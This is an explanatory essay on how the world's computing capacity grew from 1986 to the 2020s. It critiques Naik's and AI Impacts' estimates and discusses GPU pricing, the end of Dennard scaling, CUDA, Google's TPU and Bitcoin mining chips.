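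This power limit explains only part of the record, because it came just three years before the inventory ends. It may have contributed to the fall in general-purpose performance growth from 70% a year in the 1990s to 42% after 2000. But graphics chips had taken the lead earlier, while CPUs were still getting faster at the expected rate.

### Who paid for the chips

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the manufacturer sells a thousand or a hundred million. A hypothetical $100 million design would add $1,000 to the price of each chip in a run of 100,000, but $2 in a run of 50 million. The National Research Council describes a cycle in computing in which larger volumes lowered the price of a system, the lower price opened larger markets, and the profits paid for the next generation.

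Graphics chips reached such volumes through the PC, and not only through PCs bought for gaming. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated shipments at 106 million in the fourth quarter of 2007, 17% more than in the third (Dow, 2008, *Overall GPU market was up an impressive 17%, notebooks lead*). By the firm's count, Intel was the largest supplier overall, and Nvidia was the largest only in desktop PCs. Intel's graphics processors were modest and built into the chipsets of ordinary computers. The average graphics chip was therefore much slower than the gaming cards in performance charts, and the growth rates of those cards may not hold for the whole stock.

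Phones and appliances also drove the growth of signal processors and microcontrollers. The world had 3.4 billion mobile phones in 2007, according to the *Science* article as copied by Leitl, and each needed a signal processor. A car of the period contained dozens of microprocessors for systems such as the engine, brakes and airbags. *Embedded Systems*, an appendix to a textbook on computer architecture, estimates that manufacturers sold 300 million embedded processors in 2000, twice the number for desktop computers. The estimate covers only 32-bit and 64-bit designs, so it leaves out the simplest microcontrollers. Prices started at 20 cents for an embedded processor, compared with $100 for a desktop processor.

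Sales volume cannot be the whole explanation, because CPUs had it too. Almost every PC with a graphics chip also contained a CPU, which usually cost more. For graphics chips, volume paid for a new design about every 18 months, in up-to-date manufacturing technology. Specialised chips with fewer buyers could not keep that pace, and they had to compete with CPUs that improved by 40% a year without any effort from the customer. A chip that started out ten times as fast as a CPU would have lost its whole lead in just under seven years (1.4^6.8 ≈ 10) unless someone paid to redesign it. Dally et al. similarly argue that people tolerated the overhead of general-purpose chips as long as they could wait for a faster CPU.

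Buyers were also willing to pay for capacity they seldom used. The National Research Council compares a PC to a car with a 200-horsepower engine, which needs about 20 horsepower to cruise on a motorway. Drivers pay for the rest because they want it when they overtake. Similarly, people buy graphics cards for the most demanding moments of a game, even if the cards are idle for the rest of the day. This kind of demand raises installed capacity, which is what Hilbert and López's inventory measures, much more than it raises the amount of computing done.

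### A CPU and a graphics card in 2000 and 2006

Owens and colleagues compare two high-end products of 2006. ATI's Radeon X1900 XTX graphics card reached 240 billion FLOP/s in a test program. Intel's Pentium Extreme Edition 965, a CPU with two cores, had a theoretical peak of 25.6 billion FLOP/s. The card was 9.4 times as fast, even though the comparison favours the CPU by setting the card's measured speed against a theoretical peak that programs rarely reach.

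No graphics card from 2000 has a rating comparable to the 240 billion, because pixel hardware at the time could perform only a few built-in operations on colours, in a format with 8 bits for each of red, green and blue. Floating-point arithmetic reached the pixel stage in 2002, with ATI's Radeon 9700. One can still apply the growth factors backwards from 2006 to see what they imply for 2000.

| | Rating in 2006 (billion FLOP/s) | Annual growth factor | Implied equivalent in 2000 (billion FLOP/s) |
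|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 25.6 (peak) | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Graphics card, growing like pixels per second | 240 (measured) | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Graphics card, growing like vertices per second | 240 (measured) | 2.3 | 1.6 |

On these assumptions, the graphics card of 2000 had between half and three times the capacity of the CPU. Over the next six years, the ratio of graphics card to CPU capacity grew by a factor of 3.2 at the slower rate and about 20 at the faster one. The range is wide because the graphics chip processes pixels and vertices in different parts, which manufacturers expanded at different speeds.

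Progress from one card to the next was sometimes even faster. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra reached 53 billion FLOP/s in the same test program, and its successor, the GeForce 7800 GTX, reached 165 billion. One such jump is weak evidence about the 21-year average, but it makes the inventory's figures for 2000 to 2007 easier to believe. The 81% annual growth in performance per device is well within the range Owens and his co-authors give for graphics chips.

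### Is the growth an artefact of the ratings?

These ratings arguably exaggerate the growth, because they count operations that were useful only for graphics. The cards of 2006 could not work directly with whole numbers or individual bits, which made them a poor choice for encryption. They also lacked the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific calculations need. A pixel program could read from anywhere in the card's memory but could write only to the position of its own pixel. To calculate anything else, a programmer had to reformulate the problem as a graphics task, which usually required expertise in both graphics and the problem itself. Nearly all owners could therefore use the 240 billion operations per second only for graphics.

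The weaknesses of MIPS as a unit add to the problem, and even among graphics chips the kind of arithmetic being counted changed. *Graphics and Computing GPUs*, another textbook appendix, traces this arithmetic from simple table look-ups through whole numbers to 32-bit and then 64-bit floating-point numbers. Counting only floating-point operations gives the early chips almost no capacity, which makes later growth look too fast. Treating an 8-bit colour operation as equal to a 32-bit multiplication overrates those chips and makes the growth look too slow.

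The best evidence that the growth was real is the number of pixels and vertices that graphics chips could process per second, which is the job people bought them to do. These rates grew by 70% and 130% a year, while CPU performance grew by 40%. Neither rate is measured in instructions or floating-point operations, so the difference cannot be an artefact of the conversion to MIPS. However, the rates do not show that a unit of graphics capacity was worth as much as a unit of CPU capacity, which is assumed when the two are added into one world total.

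Arithmetic ratings also grew faster than the rate at which chips could fetch numbers from memory. According to Owens, a top Nvidia card from 2002 could perform 2 floating-point operations for every number it fetched, while one from 2003 could perform 2.66 and one from 2004 nearly 6. A program that performed only two operations on each number it fetched would have gained nothing from this increase. Graphics programs performed more, so they did gain, but probably by less than the ratings increased.

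Assuming that memory held back all graphics work, and dividing the graphics capacity of 2007 by three, gives a rough upper bound on this effect. Annual growth in application-specific capacity between 1986 and 2007 then falls from 86% to 77%, which is still well above the 61% for general-purpose computers.

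## Carrying the trend forward from 2007, and the 2016 check against spending

Hilbert and López put the world's installed capacity in 2007 at 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second. The following table shows that total projected forward at the 1986–2007 growth rates of general-purpose capacity (61%), total capacity (81%) and application-specific capacity (86%), and at the 2000–2007 growth rate of total capacity (95%).

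| Annual growth after 2007 | Multiple by 2014 | Total in 2014 (IPS) | Multiple by 2016 | Total in 2016 (IPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 28 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 73 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 81% | 64 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 209 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 86% | 77 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 266 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| 95% | 107 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 408 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The 86% row applies the application-specific growth rate to the whole total, much as Grace did. If the general-purpose 3% of the total grew at its own rate of 61% instead, the 2016 figure would be only about 2% lower. Using the total's more recent growth rate of 95% would raise the 2016 figure by half.

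In 2014 Naik published an extrapolated range that starts near the 81% and 86% rows and extends far beyond them. In 2016 AI Impacts argued that the world could not have paid for that much hardware, and that growth since 2007 had been at most 25% a year.

### What "tripled" can mean

At 86% a year, capacity triples about every 21 months, or about five times between 2007 and 2016. If it tripled only once in those nine years, it grew by 3^(1/9) − 1, or 13%, a year.

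The word can also describe the gap between two growth paths. Hardware that grows at 86% a year pulls ahead of hardware that grows at 61%, and ends up three times as large when

(1.86 / 1.61)^t = 3, so t = ln 3 / ln(1.86 / 1.61) ≈ 7.6 years

In that time the faster path multiplies capacity by 112 and the slower one by 37.

When Grace says that the world's hardware "should have tripled by now", she uses "tripled" in the 21-month sense, to describe growth in the two years after Naik's estimate, not growth since 2007. The statement is a premise she used to set up a puzzle, not a finding. She solved the puzzle by rejecting the estimate for 2014 and concluding that growth had slowed sharply.

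AI Impacts' replacement estimate implies that capacity grew by a factor of 1 to 7.5 between 2007 and the end of 2015. The geometric mean of those two factors is 2.7, close to a single tripling over the whole period. A claim that capacity "tripled" could therefore come from either calculation, even though the growth rate is 85% a year in the earlier one and about 12% in this one. Neither calculation compares application-specific with general-purpose hardware, so the 7.6-year figure follows only from the 1986–2007 rates.

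### Naik's range for 2014

Naik compiled his notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know, among other things, how quickly a government or large company could gather computing power to try to build artificial general intelligence. MIRI's *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)* presents them as a "quick and dirty" starting point for more thorough research.

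Naik guessed that the world's computers could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS if they all ran at full capacity, which is 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. He put the computation actually being done at 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS. He didn't explain how he derived either range. The bottom of the capacity range is slightly below what the 1986–2007 rates imply for 2014. The top is 66 times the projection at 86% growth, and no growth rate in the inventory gives a projection near it.

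A misreading may explain part of the excess. Naik took the inventory's 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second for general-purpose computers in 2007 as an estimate of the computations carried out, but the figure measures capacity. Hilbert and López describe it in their 2011 abstract as what humankind "was able to" carry out, and López and Hilbert call their computing measure "maximum installed capacity". They estimate that people used only 6–9% of that capacity, which would make Naik's figure for actual use 11 to 17 times too high.

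The mistake matters because Naik's range for capacity is exactly 100 times his range for use. That ratio fits a claim he cites from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that home computers use 0.1–1% of their capacity. Projecting the 2007 total to 2014 gives about 1.5 × 10^22. Treating this as actual use and multiplying by 100 gives 1.5 × 10^24, close to the top of his capacity range. If Naik reasoned this way, he allowed for idle time twice, because the 2007 total already assumes that every device runs all the time.

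The top of Naik's range for use, 10 zettaFLOPS, is also too high to fit his own energy estimate. He estimated that all computing consumed about one petawatt-hour a year, an average of 114 gigawatts. The GTX 980 Ti, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2015, performs at most 5.63 trillion FLOP/s and draws up to 250 watts, according to PC Perspective's *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 Ti 6GB Review* (2015). Performing 10 zettaFLOPS on these cards would take about 440 gigawatts, nearly four times Naik's total, and most hardware in 2014 was less efficient. This test cannot rule out his range for capacity, because idle hardware draws little power. That range has to be tested against something else, such as the cost of the hardware.

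### AI Impacts' calculation, step by step

AI Impacts (2016) started from a price of $3 per GFLOPS (billion FLOP/s) for the cheapest hardware it knew of. If hardware lasts three years, one GFLOPS costs $1 a year. The bottom of Naik's range, 10^13 GFLOPS, would cost $10^13 a year. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $8 × 10^13, so the world would have spent 13% of it on computing hardware. At the top of the range, the share would be 1,300%.

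Grace's post compares the value of the hardware with the world's wealth instead of its income. She tripled Naik's range to bring it up to 2016 and found that the hardware would be worth 40% to 4,000% of that wealth. She considered whether most hardware might belong to large projects that get it unusually cheaply, but the Titan supercomputer, built from CPUs and GPUs, had cost no less per FLOP/s than its components. An error in the wealth figure could not explain the result either, because the comparison with world product comes out much the same.

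AI Impacts then made its own estimate from annual spending on hardware.

| Step | Calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2015 | From market reports | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Capacity bought in 2015 | Divide by $3 per GFLOPS | 10^20 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Stock at the end of 2015 | Multiply by three years | 3 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Allowance for other errors | Divide the low end by four | 7.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
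| Comparison with 2007 | Raise the low end to the 2007 total | 2 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Annual growth since 2007 | (stock / 2 × 10^20)^(1/9) − 1 | 0% | 25% |

The spending range is wide because the market reports disagreed. Statista, a market data company, expected spending of $418 billion in 2012 in one set of figures, but another set began at $987 billion in 2013. AI Impacts could not explain the difference, which is far too large to be one year's growth.

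Multiplying by three assumes that people bought as much hardware in each of the two previous years as in 2015. If purchases were growing at a rate g, the stock would instead be

additions in 2015 × (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)^2)

The bracket equals 3 with no growth, but only 1.83 with growth of 86% a year. AI Impacts points out that, oddly, assuming faster growth makes this method's estimate of total hardware smaller. The estimate would be larger if hardware lasts longer than three years. Weighing these and other errors, AI Impacts guessed that the true figure was probably lower than the estimate, but by less than a factor of four.

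AI Impacts found it reassuring that its final range amounts to only 0.3–1.9% of world product. But the 1.9% is the $1,500 billion spending figure the estimate started from, divided by a world product of $80,000 billion. It would be the same at any price per GFLOPS, so it isn't evidence that the capacity estimate is right.

### The lower bound and the 2007 total

The 0% at the bottom of the growth range comes from an assumption. AI Impacts' calculation from spending gave a low end of 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than half of the 2007 total, which would mean that the world's capacity had shrunk by about 10% a year. AI Impacts judged this unlikely and used the 2007 total as the low end instead. That is reasonable if the 2007 total is right. But something is probably wrong with the calculation's inputs if they allow capacity to have shrunk over nine years in which hardware got better and cheaper.

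One candidate is the 2007 total, which AI Impacts concedes may be an overestimate. It can be roughly checked against shipments of graphics chips, which Jon Peddie Research counted at 106 million in the last quarter of 2007. If manufacturers had shipped that many every quarter and the chips lasted three years, about 1.3 billion would have been in use. The average chip would have needed a capacity of about 140 billion instructions per second to supply the inventory's 1.8 × 10^20.

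This is close to the 165 billion FLOP/s of Nvidia's GeForce 7800 GTX gaming card, although the average chip was far slower. If we assume a longer life of five years, the required average falls to 85 billion, which still seems high. The comparison counts one instruction as one floating-point operation, and Hilbert and López may have used another conversion. Still, their total for graphics chips could well be several times too high in FLOP/s.

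Grace's own check on the 2007 total seems more favourable, but it does not confirm the total. In a note added a few days after her post appeared, she valued the hardware of 2007 at $5 per 1,000 MIPS. That made the world's stock worth about $1 trillion, a plausible 1.5% of world product. The price came from a data series that mostly tracks general-purpose processors, but graphics chips provided more than nine tenths of the capacity. At graphics-chip prices, the same capacity would have cost much less.

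### What a GFLOPS cost in 2015

The upper bound of 25% depends on the price of $3. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) documents the source of that price. In April 2015 the project collected prices and test results for 22 machines. Six combinations of a CPU and a GPU cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOPS. Per GFLOPS, the Titan supercomputer cost $5.51, CPUs alone cost at least $11, and three years of rented cloud computing cost about $160.

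PC Perspective's review, published about a month after that survey, lists prices and peak performance for five graphics cards then on sale. The ratio of price to performance varies widely among the cards.

| Card | Price | Peak performance (GFLOPS) | Price per GFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon R9 290X | $329 | 5,630 | $0.06 |
| Nvidia GTX 980 | $499 | 4,610 | $0.11 |
| Nvidia GTX 980 Ti | $649 | 5,630 | $0.12 |
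| Nvidia Titan X | $999 | 6,140 | $0.16 |
| Nvidia Titan Black | $999 | 5,100 | $0.20 |

All five are 15 to 50 times cheaper than $3. Part of the difference arises because AI Impacts included the price of the CPU and used performance measured in tests instead of the theoretical peak. Its *Current FLOPS prices*, from November 2017, describes theoretical figures as anywhere from somewhat optimistic to ten times too high. But even at a tenth of their peak performance, the cards would have cost between $0.58 and $1.96 per GFLOPS.

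The number format probably accounts for much of the rest. The 2015 survey relied on two tests, LINPACK, which solves large systems of equations, and DGEMM, which multiplies matrices. DGEMM uses 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, and LINPACK normally does too, but the peak figures for the gaming cards are for 32-bit numbers. Many graphics chips handle 64-bit numbers poorly, and AI Impacts later found some that were up to 32 times slower with them. Its 2017 summary lists theoretical prices of $0.30 to $0.80 per GFLOPS for 64-bit work on GPUs, compared with $0.03 for the cheapest 32-bit work.

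AI Impacts has not settled the matter. In 2017 it noticed that its earlier price was 10 to 100 times what it would have estimated that year. Two years of progress could not explain the gap, and it attributed the difference to "error and noise". Its 2018 page adds that prices in the newer data appear to have been below $1 since 2008.

The $3 price is wrong for a comparison with 2007, though it may have been fair for 64-bit scientific work. Graphics chips make up most of the 2007 total, and their ratings were probably theoretical peaks for the shorter formats used in graphics. Dividing 2015 spending by a 64-bit price and comparing the result with that total therefore makes growth look slower than it was.

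The next table repeats the calculation at other prices. It keeps AI Impacts' spending range, three-year life and allowance for errors, but leaves out the last step, which raised the low end to the 2007 total.

| Price per GFLOPS | Capacity at the end of 2015 (FLOP/s) | Annual growth since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 | −10% to 25% |
| $0.30 | 7.5 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^22 | 16% to 62% |
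| $0.12 (GTX 980 Ti) | 1.9 × 10^21 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 28% to 79% |
| $0.06 (R9 290X) | 3.8 × 10^21 to 7.5 × 10^22 | 38% to 93% |

A tenfold lower price raises the maximum growth rate from 25% to 62% a year, or to 55% allowing for smaller purchases in the two earlier years. At the price of the R9 290X, even growth of 86% a year since 2007 would fit within the spending limit. Overestimating the 2007 total has the same effect as overestimating the price, so if that total was ten times too high, growth was again between 16% and 62%.

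The objection to Naik's range is also much weaker. At $0.12 per GFLOPS and a three-year hardware life, 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost $400 billion a year, or half a percent of world product. The top of the range, 10^24, would still have cost half of world product a year, so AI Impacts was right to reject it.

### Why the trend still cannot have continued

The lower price means AI Impacts' upper bound is too low, but the new bound is too high to be a realistic estimate. It would be reached only if every dollar spent on hardware bought graphics processing at the price of a good gaming card. The money also pays for CPUs, screens, memory, disks and cases, and many buyers choose slower or more expensive processors. AI Impacts' errors about the price and about what people bought therefore partly cancel. If a tenth of the money had gone into graphics chips at $0.30 per GFLOPS, the range would have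 been the same as the one AI Impacts calculated at $3.

Counting chips gives a check that doesn't depend on price. If the world's capacity had grown 86% a year from 2007, it would have been 5.2 × 10^22 instructions per second in 2016. If each instruction counts as one floating-point operation, that equals the capacity of more than nine billion GTX 980 Ti cards, or more than one for every person alive.

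If manufacturers had kept shipping PC graphics chips at the rate of late 2007, about 1.3 billion would have been in use. To match the projection, the average chip would have needed the performance of seven GTX 980 Ti cards. Smartphones had by then added many more graphics chips, but these were much slower. Even with generous allowances for them, total performance would have fallen far short of the projection. Growth must therefore have fallen well below 86% a year, regardless of the price per GFLOPS.

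### Slower price declines or weaker spending

AI Impacts offered two explanations for a slowdown, both tentatively. Hardware prices might have stopped falling so fast, or people might have spent less because additional hardware no longer brought large returns. The two combine in a simple identity for the capacity that people buy each year:

growth factor of additions = growth factor of spending × growth factor of price-performance

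Prices are the better documented of the two. The estimates below use different hardware, but nearly all the later ones are far below the earlier pace.

| Source | Hardware and period | Annual gain in capacity per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Computing in general, the 25 years before 2017 | 78% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2000–2005 | 57% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | 23% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–2015 | 39% |
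| Epoch AI | GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, up to 2017 | 15–26% |

Both AI Impacts figures come from *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which reports a tenfold gain every four years over the long run but only every 10 to 16 years in recent data. AI Impacts found no further slowing between 2011 and 2017. It also warned that errors were more likely to remain in its data if they led to results it found believable.

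Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs and finds that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.95 years for the best card in each month. Epoch AI left out cards from before 2006 because it could not verify their ratings and doubted that they were comparable, so its data cannot show what happened to GPU prices around 2007.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, use Epoch AI's GPU data but adjust prices for inflation and allow the trend to change in 2015. They print base-10 logarithms as percentages, which makes the changes look smaller than they were. Their 14.2% a year for GPUs up to 2015 means that a dollar bought 10^0.142, or 1.39, times as much capacity each year as the year before, and the price of a given capacity fell by 28% a year. In their CPU results, the rate of decline in the cost of computing fell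 by more than half after 2005, although they write in their abstract that the decline slowed in the mid-2010s but not earlier.

Data-centre GPUs show a similar trend. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that 32-bit performance doubled every 1.67 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Performance therefore grew by about 51% a year and prices by 15%, so performance per dollar rose by roughly 32% a year. 64-bit performance took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double because Nvidia gave it lower priority. A price index based on 64-bit tests would therefore understate the progress of these chips, and AI Impacts' $3 figure probably relies on such tests.

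Under this identity, the spending needed for a given growth in capacity depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves. If a dollar bought 78% more capacity every year, growth of 86% required spending to rise by only 1.86/1.78 − 1, or about 5%, a year, roughly the pace of the world economy at the time. If price-performance had improved by 33% a year, the same growth would have required spending to rise by 40% a year, reaching 21 times its initial level after nine years.

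The 78% may be too high for the years before 2007. Epoch AI lists two earlier studies, by William Nordhaus and by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, that put the long-run gain at tenfold in slightly more than five years, or about 55% a year. At that rate, spending would have had to rise by about 20% a year before 2007, and the required growth rate would still have doubled afterwards.

The figures AI Impacts collected do not suggest that spending fell. Research and Markets, a seller of market reports, put annual revenue growth at 5.4% between 2005 and 2009. Statista's forecast of $987 billion for 2013 and $1,075 billion for 2015 implies growth of 4.4% a year. Forecasts are weak evidence, and total spending could have kept growing while people bought more phones and fewer high-end graphics cards. But slower price declines can explain most of the slowdown without any fall in spending.

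Graphics cards illustrate the change. ATI's Radeon X1900 XTX reached 240 billion FLOP/s in a test program in 2006, and the Titan X of 2015 had a theoretical peak of 6,140 billion. Comparing a measured result with a theoretical peak favours the newer card, but still implies growth of only 43% a year, whereas application-specific chips improved by an average of 81% a year between 2000 and 2007. All five cards in PC Perspective's review used the same 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology. The GTX 980 Ti's peak was no higher than that of the R9 290X, an older card at half the price.

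If price-performance improves by 33% a year and spending grows by 4.5%, capacity grows by about 39% a year. At that rate, capacity would have roughly doubled rather than tripled in the two years of Grace's calculation. Between 2007 and 2016 it would have grown about 19-fold, to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than twice AI Impacts' upper bound and about a fourteenth of the projection that assumes 86% annual growth.

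Any error in the 2007 total carries over into that estimate. AI Impacts' page now opens with a warning that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. It refers readers to AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), whose best guess of 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s is barely higher than the figure that 39% annual growth would have produced by 2016. Either the average buyer gained much less than price-performance data suggest, or the inventory's 2007 total was too high.

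## Graphics chips become programmable and AI gets its own chips, 2006 to 2020

Graphics chips supplied more than nine tenths of the computing capacity that Hilbert and López counted for 2007, but almost none of that capacity was usable for AI. Programmers could use most of the chips only for drawing images, and the neural networks behind today's AI systems did not yet outperform other methods. Both of these changed within about five years, while progress in CPUs, the obvious alternative to graphics chips, kept slowing.

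### Why CPUs slowed down

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The power that a transistor draws as it switches is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor by a factor of 1.4 in each direction, its capacitance and voltage can both fall by a factor of 1.4 while its frequency rises by the same factor. The transistor then draws half as much power, and twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip draws no more power than before. This rule is known as Dennard scaling and dates to a 1974 paper, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Cruz (2019).

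The rule failed in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much without making the transistors leak current. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged and doubles the chip's total power. Even if the frequency stays the same, the chip draws 1.4 times as much power. Cooling limits how much power a chip can use, so some transistors have to stay idle, a problem known as "dark silicon". *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimates that an 800-watt limit reduces the potential throughput of a very large chip with 5-nanometre transistors by about 70%.

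In slides for a conference at Boston University, Thompson (2020), an MIT researcher, puts the typical clock speed at 25 megahertz in 1985 and 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that pace, it would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018. The actual 2018 chip had six cores running at 4 gigahertz. CPU performance grew by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% from 2011 to 2015 and 4% from 2015 to 2018.

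Specialised chips became a better investment as CPU improvement slowed. CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. CPUs would take less than six years to catch up with a specialised chip that was ten times better at the earlier rate, and 30 years at the later one. Thompson estimates how many specialised chips a buyer needs to justify their higher design cost.

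| Speed-up over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The 8% comes from an official US price index and may be too low. Coyle and Hampton's data imply that CPU performance per dollar grew 23% a year between 2005 and 2015. At that rate, a tenfold lead would last about 11 years, still nearly twice as long as before.

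### Opening graphics chips to other programs

In November 2006 Nvidia released the GeForce 8800, which removed the main restrictions of earlier graphics cards. It used a single type of processor for both vertices and pixels, and these processors could also work with whole numbers and write anywhere in the card's memory. CUDA, which followed in 2007, let programmers use them without having to express their programs as graphics operations.

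A CUDA programmer writes a function in a version of the ordinary programming language C, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it at once. Each copy has a number that determines which part of the data it handles. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, copy 5 adds the fifth number of one list to the fifth number of the other.

Only new chips gained this ability. CUDA did not run on older Nvidia cards or on other companies' chips, and at the end of 2007 Intel was selling more graphics chips than Nvidia. Most of the graphics capacity in the 2007 inventory therefore never became available for other work. Owners eventually scrapped those chips and bought programmable ones.

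Neural networks suited the new chips. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Developers find the weights by *training* the network on examples. Using the trained network is called *inference*.

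The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. In an annual competition, programs had five guesses at what each picture showed. Fuchs and Wentzlaff report that AlexNet cut the share of pictures with no correct guess from 26% to 15.3%, and that a network called VGG-16 cut it to 7.3% in 2014.

Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, write that neural networks could not compete with other methods of image recognition before specialised processors took hold. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, credit the networks' later success to newly available large data sets as well as to hardware. A programmable graphics chip of 2007 could have done the arithmetic slowly, but few people would have known how to use it for neural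 networks.

### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips into its data centres as early as 2006. They decided against it because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare CPUs at almost no cost. In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition. The company bought GPUs for training and designed its own chip, the TPU, for inference. It had the TPU running in its data centres within 15 months.

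The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running sum. Reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic, so the cells pass values to their neighbours instead of fetching them again.

The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* explains the principle with a grid of two by two cells. Suppose the top cells hold the weights 1 and 2, the bottom cells hold 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The results should be 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. The 5 enters the top row from the left, and the 6 enters the bottom row one clock tick later. At every tick, inputs move one cell to the right and sums move one cell down.

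| Tick | Top left (1) | Top right (2) | Bottom left (3) | Bottom right (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | next input | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | next input | next input | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |

The 6 has to start later so that it meets the sum arriving from above. The top left cell is free again at the second tick and can start on the next pair of inputs, so the whole grid is soon busy. In the TPU, each input takes part in 256 multiplications after a single read from memory. All 65,536 cells can do a multiplication and an addition at each of 700 million ticks per second:

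65,536 × 2 × 7 × 10^8 ≈ 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second

A single instruction can set off thousands of these steps, so the chip avoids most of the overhead of a CPU. Control circuits take up just 2% of its area. The average instruction takes 10 to 20 clock ticks, so the TPU executes only 35 to 70 million instructions per second. Measured in MIPS, the unit used in the 1986–2007 inventory, it would rank with a PC from the early 1990s.

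Jouppi and colleagues compared it with the CPU and GPU Google used in 2015. Each figure is for one chip (a K80 card has two).

| Chip | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Power when busy (watts) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell CPU | 2.6 (8-bit) | 145 | 51 |
| Nvidia K80 GPU | 2.8 (floating-point) | 98 | 160 |
| Google TPU | 92 (8-bit) | 40 | 34 |

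The six networks tested represented 95% of the inference in Google's data centres. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips, and its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times as high. It fell short of its 33-fold advantage in peak performance partly because it had to wait for data from memory when running four of the six networks. With the K80's faster memory, it would have been 30 to 50 times as fast.

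The test was realistic for Google but disadvantaged the GPU. Users wanted quick answers, whereas a GPU works best on large batches of requests. Google had also switched off the K80's faster mode to limit heat, and the test left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because they lacked the memory protection Google required. Part of the TPU's lead came from its short number format. With 16-bit numbers, the TPU runs at a quarter of its top speed, about 23 trillion operations per second, which reduces its peak advantage over the K80 from 33-fold to about eightfold.

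Although the TPU was specialised, Google ran speech, vision, translation and search-ranking networks on it, because all of them consist largely of matrix multiplication.

### Bitcoin chips

A Bitcoin mining chip has only one use. Miners earn new bitcoins by running a block of transactions and a trial number through SHA-256, a function that scrambles any data into a number of fixed length, and changing the trial number until the result falls below a target. Guessing is the only known way to find such a number, so a mining chip consists of many copies of the same circuit making guesses, or hashes, in parallel.

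Miners started with CPUs, then used GPUs and FPGAs, and then bought ASICs. By Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figures, the best ASICs computed about 600,000 times as many hashes per square millimetre as an early CPU. The network's total hash rate first passed one exahash (10^18 hashes) per second in 2016, according to *Bitcoin’s 7 Day Average Hashrate Hits 1 ZettaHash for First Time* (2025), which cites the data firm Glassnode. The weekly average reached one zettahash (10^21) per second in 2025. This thousandfold increase in about nine years is 115% a year, faster than application-specific capacity grew before 2007. Cook (2026) points out in *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* that other cryptocurrencies add a negligible amount.

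The growth has since stalled. The network regularly adjusts the difficulty of mining so that someone finds a block about every ten minutes. A block takes difficulty × 2^32 hashes on average, so

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 / 600 seconds

EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's mining difficulty reached a record 155.97 trillion in October 2025. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts it at 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. These difficulties imply network hash rates of 1.12 and 1.04 zettahashes per second, respectively.

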